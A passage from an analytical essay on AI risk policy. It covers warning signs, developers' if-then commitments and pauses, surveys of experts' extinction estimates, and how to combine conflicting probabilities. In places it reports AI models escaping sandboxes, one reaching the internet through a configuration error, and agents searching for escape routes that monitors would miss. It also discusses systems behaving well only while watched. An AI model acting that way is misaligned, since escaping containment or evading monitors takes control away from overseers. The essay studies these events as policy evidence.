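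"In time" means early enough to put the protocol in place. If that takes two years and the alarm comes six months before the disaster, even a perfect detector is useless. A developer can improve its chances by preparing the protocol in advance, but preparation also costs money, so the more it prepares, the less it saves by waiting.

### Will there be a warning?

Nobody knows how likely a timely warning of unfriendly AI would be, and people who otherwise agree can disagree about this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. They may impose useless or unnecessary measures if they act early, but the harm may come first if they wait for strong evidence.

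The experts think the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. There is now robust evidence about some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but the evidence about risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. A demand for solid proof is therefore hardest to meet for the danger that could do the most harm.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticise that demand in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence but argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They note that people called for more evidence as a way to delay rules on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. They propose starting with rules that help people identify and study the risks.

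In the worked example, rules of this kind raise the chance of timely detection. They are much less burdensome than a pause, and sceptics also have a reason to welcome them, since they could produce evidence that the fears are exaggerated. The history of tobacco shows that companies can call for evidence in order to stall, but it is less convincing as an argument about AI, because researchers already had strong evidence against tobacco by the 1960s and have much less about superintelligence.

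Some sceptics expect plenty of warning. Blake Richards and three other researchers claimed in the magazine Noema in 2023 that there would be visible checkpoints before AI could drive humanity extinct, giving people chances to step in. This is plausible if an AI has to gather factories, energy and money over many years, because purchases such as power stations would be hard to overlook.

The opposing view is that the decisive failure may give no usable warning, because an AI that understands how people monitor it could behave well until they can no longer stop it. Even agents that weren't trying to deceive anyone have gone unnoticed for a while. OpenAI detected the July break-in at Hugging Face only after it was over.

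People also have to act on a warning when they get one. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise made in 2020 to pause AI development if an AI system seemed to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. It argues that systems have now done these things or come close, so companies should pause as if they had made the promise.

A sceptic can reply that people in 2020 would have drawn the line in the wrong place, because they would have expected such behaviour only from much more dangerous systems. On this view, moving the line now is a sensible response to better information. But anyone can say this each time a system crosses a line. The reply is more convincing if the sceptic says in advance what evidence would still make them stop.

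These arguments suggest that the chance of a timely warning is probably high for agents that make clumsy mistakes but could be very low for a system that outthinks the people watching it. An if-then commitment is therefore a much better plan for the first kind of system, and someone mainly worried about the second has a reason to want burdensome safeguards before any warning appears.

### Learning before the technology spreads

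Society can also gather evidence while gradually adopting a technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that is more productive but may do serious harm. Society learns over time whether it does. It is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, as people become more confident that it is safe.

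The delay is valuable because harm can be irreversible. If every sector could return to its old methods at the first sign of trouble, people would lose little by adopting the technology early. But a hospital that has dismissed its radiologists can't rehire them all in a week. The more sectors depend on the technology when the harm appears, the more of them may be unable to give it up.

Surprisingly, faster growth in a technology's productivity can also make slower adoption best in the model, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to that productivity. A technology that improves quickly offers larger benefits, but it also does more damage if it goes wrong, so learning about it first is more valuable. In the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt the technology in the wrong way when they don't bear all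 of the damage themselves, and that applying the same rule to every sector helps but usually isn't enough.

Gans (2024) argues that the case for delaying AI adoption depends on how people learn about its harms. If they learn mainly by using AI, slower adoption also slows learning, which weakens or even reverses the case for delay. He also warns that the prospect of regulation can itself discourage useful inventions. In one study he cites, patents on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of legal liability became possible.

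Suppose a new AI controller for water plants is thought to have a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a small trial would expose such a flaw with a probability of 10% each month. After a year without trouble, the probability of a flaw falls to about 3%. Without the trial, it stays at 10% however long people wait. A small, reversible trial is therefore better than either a ban or immediate use everywhere. However, the trial would not detect a flaw that caused failure only once the controller ran every plant in the country.

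Governments and companies have less reason to wait for evidence before adopting a safeguard if they can easily drop it later. Suppose the developer in the worked example could cancel the protocol after a year and recover 8 of the 10 it had spent, and an independent study would show by then whether the danger was real. Adopting the protocol now would be worth 70 if the danger is real and −2 if it isn't, so it would be worthwhile if the probability of real danger exceeded 2.8%, rather than 12.5%.

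### Anthropic drops its pledge

Developers have tried if-then commitments since September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's policy matched levels of capability with safeguards, and the company promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

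In May 2025, one of these triggers led Anthropic to adopt its third level of safeguards, which includes filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with making it develop these filters, and considers their cost to the company reasonable.

But on 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a new version without the pledge to pause, partly because the test results were unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish, so they detect risks too late.

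The other main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if the company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company also doubted that it could meet the hardest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had described the strongest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

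Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a serious weakness in any if-then commitment where the developer decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold. In the worked example, a developer that ignores half of the true alarms has only a 35% chance of timely detection, however good its tests are.

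The pledge was also weaker than it looked, because an escape clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky had recommended such clauses in 2024 to protect responsible developers, and he later led the work on the 2026 version. In a post about that version, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments".

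In the February version, Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

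For now, "highly capable" means that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic is close to that, but the two figures use different baselines, and METR attributes only part of the acceleration to AI. It is therefore unclear whether a model has reached the threshold, and Anthropic complained about this kind of ambiguity.

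Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise one won't keep. They fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Frequent revision is a good way to learn from experience, but it makes the policy less reliable as a promise, because a developer under pressure can change the trigger condition before it is met.

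### OpenAI's threshold and its pauses

The version of OpenAI's framework that Karnofsky described had a stricter rule, under which OpenAI would not develop a model further if its risk was still "critical" after safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI rewrote the framework to require safeguards during a Critical model's development. On 1 September 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

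Astra set off this trigger, but OpenAI began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers got the full capabilities. This may be consistent even with the old rule, which applied to the risk left after safeguards, but the result depended on OpenAI's judgement of its own safeguards.

Incidents rather than test results seem to have caused OpenAI's training pauses. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused work on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused some of the training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

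The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments during the pause. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, though OpenAI says they found no easy route that would also hide their activity from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

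The September pause therefore provided information as well as responding to an alarm. Eleven days of testing revealed weaknesses that OpenAI hadn't known about, which gave anyone who thought its agents were safely contained good reason to reconsider. The pause also led to a lasting change, with OpenAI barring internet access for the training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

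The pauses are less encouraging as a test of if-then commitments, because in both cases the evidence was an escape that had already happened. The escapes did limited harm, so OpenAI could learn from them and carry on. A developer can't rely on learning from an escape if a system's first escape would be a catastrophe.

### What has happened since October

Since OpenAI resumed training, both companies have moved towards slowing down before an alarm. On 19 October Anthropic published a roadmap that includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

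No incident prompted Anthropic's delay of about six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety work and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress on safety is unsatisfactory in January.

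In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he thinks developers must slow down enough to proceed safely. He wants a law that requires testing and limits how fast AI can improve itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei says careful work can make the risks very small but doesn't really argue for it.

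OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards.

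OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A single number is harder to dispute than a judgement that a model could help to make a weapon, so it might avoid some of the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic. But perplexity doesn't measure danger directly. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they can do once given tools and further training, which is presumably why OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests.

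Under the simplest kind of if-then commitment, a developer can carry on until there is evidence of danger. Both companies' plans reverse this, so a developer would have to wait for evidence of adequate safeguards. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, because the developer would then have to stop instead of carrying on. Anthropic's old policy had already moved some way from the simple rule. From October 2024, Anthropic required a positive case that its models were far enough from the thresholds, and when its biological tests proved ambiguous, it adopted the safeguards anyway. The new rule suits people who doubt that a warning would come in time. But if the danger isn't real, it holds developers back more than the simple rule does, and a developer could be stuck for years if nobody can say what evidence would be enough.

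A short delay can be worthwhile even if it reduces risk only slightly. Based on Charles Jones's health figures, a year's delay must lower the chance of extinction by about half a percentage point to be worthwhile, so a six-week delay across the whole industry would have to lower it by only about 0.06 percentage points. A delay by one company does less harm to the public, because people can use its competitors' models, but it probably also reduces the risk less, because those competitors continue their work.

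Delays may cost developers less than they fear. Amodei described the delays as costly, yet Anthropic's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's share price is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a year-long delay. Anthropic will have to decide in January whether its safeguards are good enough to begin training, and it has chosen to make that judgement itself.

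## What disagreement about the probability changes

In January, Anthropic will decide whether its safeguards are good enough, and outsiders will judge that decision using very different estimates of the danger. Some put the risk of catastrophe from AI below 1%, and others above 50%. This gap matters a lot for some safety measures and hardly at all for others.

### How far apart the estimates are

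The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it asked people who had published at six leading venues how likely AI progress was to eventually lead to human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered. Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. Even without the most extreme tenth of the answers, the estimates ranged from 0% to 70%.

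The wording of the question affected the estimates. When AI Impacts asked a smaller group about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. This should have been lower than the estimate for the broader question, not higher, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

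AI Impacts published its next edition in September 2026, from answers it had collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers, about a tenth replied, and it analysed 1,580 of the replies. On the general question, the median had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean had risen to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion can double the median. The researchers answered well before the incidents of July 2026.

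The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In spring 2026, according to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked them how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports the median answers.

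| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

These figures are not directly comparable with those from AI Impacts, because only the Institute would count a disaster that killed a billion people but from which civilisation recovered, and only AI Impacts would count a permanent loss of human control that killed nobody. AI Impacts' general question also has no deadline.

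Other surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. A loss of $100 billion is under 1% of what Covid-19 cost the United States. Using this definition, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030.

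Estimates reported in the news tend to be higher. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" for the same period, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

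### Why informed people disagree

Some of the spread in estimates comes from how surveys select and question people, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that both can distort the results. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. If different wording can move a date by 56 years, it can probably change estimates of the risk of extinction too.

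Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. At a public event at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to a version of the AI Impacts question was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference between the audience and AI researchers to who attends such events, but also notes that the question asked about "unimpeded" AI advances. The AI Impacts sample may be skewed the other way, because people at the leading AI companies now publish less and are probably underrepresented in it.

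Each side sometimes attributes the other's view to self-interest, saying that worried people want donations or that sceptics want to get rich. Nielsen finds this too easy, because many worried people have given up far better-paid work and sceptics want to stay alive as much as anyone. He thinks the disagreement comes mostly from sincere differences in what people assume.

Two people who put the risk from AI at 1% and 10% may mean different things by "risk". Nielsen observes that many people dismiss the whole danger because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible, although an obedient system could also help somebody develop a terrible weapon. Swoboda and colleagues separate accidents and misuse from the danger of AI systems with their own goals, and complain that writers on both sides use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably.

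People also disagree about how well society will cope. Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that people will deal with the dangers as they arise, as they did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. He accepts that this usually works, but fears that AI could produce dangerous discoveries faster than institutions can adapt. He recalls Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake is a good reason to be wary of confident sceptics, but experts have also predicted disasters that never came.

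The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a test of whether discussion would narrow the gap. The 22 participants disagreed about the risk and worked together to find out why. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about the risk by 2100.

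Neither side moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time. The sceptics evidently saw some danger in advanced AI but expected it to take much longer to arrive, which leaves people more time to prepare.

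Shared evidence can push the two groups further apart in percentage points. Suppose both think an incident is twice as likely if the danger is real as it is otherwise. If one occurs, the concerned participants should raise their estimate of the risk from 20% to 33%, but the sceptics only from 0.12% to 0.24%. The events of the next few years may therefore not bring the groups to agreement.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

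This could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that people who aren't worried don't bother to learn them. The sceptics in the Institute's project had studied the arguments at length and still put the risk at 0.12%, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Even with some experts unfamiliar with the arguments, 78% of those in Field's survey agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

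People's workplaces may affect their views too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more doubtful than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers see results that outsiders don't, which is a reason to listen to them, but people who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join these companies.

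Finally, people disagree about what evidence should count. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning, stresses the practical obstacles to turning a harmful design on a computer into a working weapon. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a clever enough system could trick people into doing the practical work. His claim is open to Khlaaf's objection because nobody can test it without such a system.

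Single figures in a survey also make respondents look surer than they are. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Combining conflicting estimates

Suppose an official has two advisers, one who puts the risk at 10% and one who puts it at 0.1%. The simple average is

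(10% + 0.1%) ÷ 2 = 5.05%.

Another common method uses odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, and a probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, or 0.001. The geometric mean of the two is the square root of their product:

√(0.111 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0105,

which is a probability of about 1.0%.

The simple average is right if one adviser's estimate is correct and the official has no idea whose. Suppose a hospital has mixed up two patients' files, one implying a 10% risk from an operation and the other 0.1%. A patient whose file is equally likely to be either one faces a risk of 5.05%.

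The geometric mean makes more sense if both advisers have studied the same evidence and made mistakes in reading it. If the true risk is about 1%, one of them has overestimated it tenfold and the other has underestimated it tenfold, and the geometric mean cancels the two mistakes. It also gives the same result whether the official combines the estimates before or after the advisers adjust them for new evidence. Suppose they learn of an incident that is twice as likely if the danger is real. The geometric mean is then 2.1% in either order, while the simple average is 9.6% if the official combines the estimates first and 9.2% if the advisers adjust them first.

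Both methods can give one person too much influence. If the sceptical adviser said one in a billion, the geometric mean would fall to about 0.001%, while the simple average would still be 5%. The more worried adviser largely decides the simple average, which hardly changes whether the sceptic says 0.1% or zero. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) used a geometric mean to combine estimates of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for an accidental biological or chemical disaster, and got 2.6%, whereas the simple average would have been 4.3%.

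Adding more estimates helps only if they are at least partly independent. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and the median answer was 10%, with 90% of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the answers probably repeat what was in the models' training data, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. An official who added these answers to the pool would mostly be counting the same human opinions again. The same problem applies, less severely, to human experts who have all read the same few books.

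Some philosophers hold that a person can reasonably keep their own estimate when others disagree. David Christensen gives the example of two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who work out their shares of a restaurant bill. If one gets $43 and the other $45, both should become less confident. But if one gets a share larger than the whole bill, the other can ignore it. Thomas Kelly has argued that someone who has weighed the evidence correctly needn't change their view merely because someone else has weighed it badly.

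Each side in the dispute about AI thinks the other's estimate is as clearly wrong as the impossible share of the bill. A person who keeps their own estimate needs a reason that the other side could also recognise, such as a better record on similar questions. AI experts know more about the technology than superforecasters do. Superforecasters have a good record of predicting events within a few years, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

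Advisers also have a practical reason to report their own estimates, even if they would act on a combined one. If they all moved to the group's average before speaking, the official would hear the same figure from everyone and wouldn't know they had disagreed. The official, who may not have a considered estimate of their own, still has to combine the advisers' figures or find a way to decide without combining them.

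The method used to average the probability estimates can change which policy is best. The corrected version of Jones's model has a break-even probability of 2.4%, so a national programme is justified at the simple average of 5.05% but not at the geometric mean of 1.0%. In the earlier monitoring example, waiting with an alarm in place is the better choice at 5.05%, and doing nothing is better at 1.0%.

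### When the gap matters

The official often doesn't need a combined estimate, because every adviser's figure leads to the same decision. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which has £1 billion to lose if an AI system gets out of control, is considering three measures.

- Incident reporting would prevent one such loss in 100. It also saves £100,000 more than it costs by catching ordinary faults.
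- An outside audit costs £500,000 and would prevent one such loss in ten.
- A long delay costs £60 million and would prevent half of such losses.

The table shows what each measure is worth, in millions of pounds, to people with different credences in the loss. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Break-even probability | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
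| Outside audit | 0.5% | −0.4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 24.5 |
| Long delay | 12% | −59.5 | −55 | −35 | 65 |

People who put the probability of unfriendly AI at 0.1%, 1%, 5% or 25% should all want incident reporting. All but those at 0.1% should also want the audit, and only those at 25% should want the delay. People at 5% and 25% should therefore agree about the audit despite being 20 percentage points apart, while people at 0.1% and 1% should disagree about it despite being less than one point apart.

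The size of a disagreement is therefore a poor guide to whether it is worth settling. If one of the company's directors puts the probability at 5% and another at 25%, they gain nothing by arguing about it before they order the audit. They could gain a lot by settling it before they decide on the delay. Suppose they think each figure is equally likely to be correct. At the average of 15%, the delay is worth £15 million, so they should choose it. If they could first find out which figure was right, they would delay only at 25%, where the delay is worth £65 million. There is a one-in-two chance of that, so the plan would be worth £32.5 million. They should therefore be willing to pay up to the difference, £17.5 million, for research that settled the question.

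### Agreeing on the risk but not on the response

People with similar estimates of the risk can still want very different things. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high, but he stays because he believes his work lowers it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Palisade Research, which conducted the interviews, admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts, so the interviews don't show how common these views are.

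The disagreement is partly about what works, and this can matter more than the probability. Suppose two directors both see a 10% chance that a dangerous AI system will cost their company £1 billion, and an audit costs £500,000. One thinks the audit would prevent one in ten such losses, which makes it worth £10 million. The other thinks a dangerous system would fool the auditors, so the audit would prevent only one in 1,000 and be worth £100,000. A third director who puts the probability at 1% but agrees with the first about the audit's effectiveness should support it, because it would be worth £1 million.

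The value of larger measures, such as a pause, also depends on more than the probability of catastrophe. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. He thinks companies exaggerate how much they depend on each other's cooperation and could stop on their own. Amodei also takes the danger seriously but thinks a pause is infeasible. If Irving is right about the companies, a promise by one of them to stop is worth much more than Amodei believes, whatever the probability of catastrophe.

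People also weigh the drawbacks differently. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers said faster AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose a slower one. But 51% had put the chance of the worst outcomes at 10% or more, so some of them probably preferred the current pace or a faster one. They may expect great benefits from AI, or doubt that slowing down would make it safer. Support for more safety research was much wider, at 72%.

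### Risks imposed on other people

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with humanity's future. Someone could agree with those companies about how likely and how good or bad every outcome would be and still make this complaint, because an expected-value calculation adds up gains and losses but leaves out whether the people at risk agreed to it. A patient may choose an operation with a 2% chance of death, but a surgeon may not perform it on an unwilling stranger, even if the stranger would probably benefit.

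In Jones's model, people weigh their own risk against their own benefits. In practice, a few companies make decisions that could affect more than eight billion people, most of whom own no shares in those companies. An executive might accept a one-in-1,000 chance of dying in return for what AI could bring. Imposing the same chance on everyone alive would mean about eight million expected deaths, and an extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

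But a rule that nobody may impose any risk without consent would forbid almost everything, since every driver slightly endangers pedestrians. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians benefit from traffic too, because it brings ambulances and food, and drivers must carry insurance. By this standard, an AI company would have to show that the people it endangers share in the benefits, which is harder than showing that total benefits exceed total harms.

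The complaint about consent can also count against safety measures. If slowing AI development delays a cure, the patients who die during the delay never agreed to wait. One could reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, but a government that forbids a company to develop a medicine does more than fail to help.

When people can't each give their consent individually, they usually vote instead, and for now opinion polls are the nearest thing to a vote on AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reports that 73% of Americans in another poll thought technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society. These answers suggest that the companies lack clear public approval for their present course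 even in the country where most of the leading ones are based, and Americans can't consent on behalf of people elsewhere.

### Acting together without agreeing

In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. ETV Bharat reported that he also cited Meta's decision to delay one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Two weeks later, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The Associated Press reported that on the same day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord providing for internal controls and outside auditors.

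Neither man had to change his mind about unfriendly AI to do this. A company has good reason to hold back a model that might embarrass it or help criminals. The accord has no legal force and fits what NDTV describes as the Trump administration's view that AI companies should regulate themselves. Both cases are good evidence that people who reject a general slowdown will accept more modest precautions, but weaker evidence that the precautions will work, since signing an accord is much easier than letting an auditor stop a profitable product.

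Sunstein calls an agreement of this kind incompletely theorised, meaning that people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. They don't have to resolve an argument that may never end, but their agreement covers only the measures that everyone's reasons support. A company that hires auditors to reassure its customers will want them to look for ordinary faults, while someone worried about unfriendly AI will also want them to check whether a model hides its intentions. Once the auditors ask for expensive access to do that, the two sides will again disagree about how probable unfriendly AI is.

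A long pause in development is much harder to agree on in this way, although both sides accept part of the case for it. According to Insider.gr, the Forecasting Research Institute found that optimists and pessimists agreed that slower progress would considerably lower the risk. Experts and superforecasters both roughly doubled their estimates when they assumed rapid progress instead. But doubling a low estimate adds much less risk than doubling a high one.

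With the health figures from Jones's model, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by about half a percentage point. If the existential catastrophes in the Institute's collaboration are treated as extinction, the sceptics, who put the risk at 0.12%, should reject a year's delay even if it removed the whole risk. The concerned participants, who put it at 20%, should accept the delay if it removed one-fortieth of the risk. Evidence about how well pauses work could not bring the two groups to agree, because the sceptics think there is too little risk to remove. The groups would need closer estimates of the probability, or some other benefit from a delay.

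Researchers still disagree about how fast AI should be developed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% of the 103 researchers surveyed by the website Cybernews in October 2026 wanted the most advanced AI slowed down. This is close to the 34% in the AI Impacts survey, though neither sample represents the whole field.

Politicians may still find a majority for slowing AI down among people with quite different concerns. After the Democrats won the US midterm elections in November 2026, investors sold shares in AI companies because they expected more scrutiny of data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. NDTV notes that Democrats have raised concerns about energy use and electricity costs as well as safety. A bill from June, which has not become law, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress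 passes protections for the public.

Someone who wants cheaper electricity and someone who fears extinction could both vote for that bill, but a measure that satisfies both may do little about the danger that only one of them believes in. One business leader quoted by NDTV expects data centres already under construction to sustain the release of new models through 2028, whatever limits follow the election. A pause designed to prevent a catastrophe would have to restrict training in existing centres, and a voter concerned only about electricity prices has much less reason to support that.
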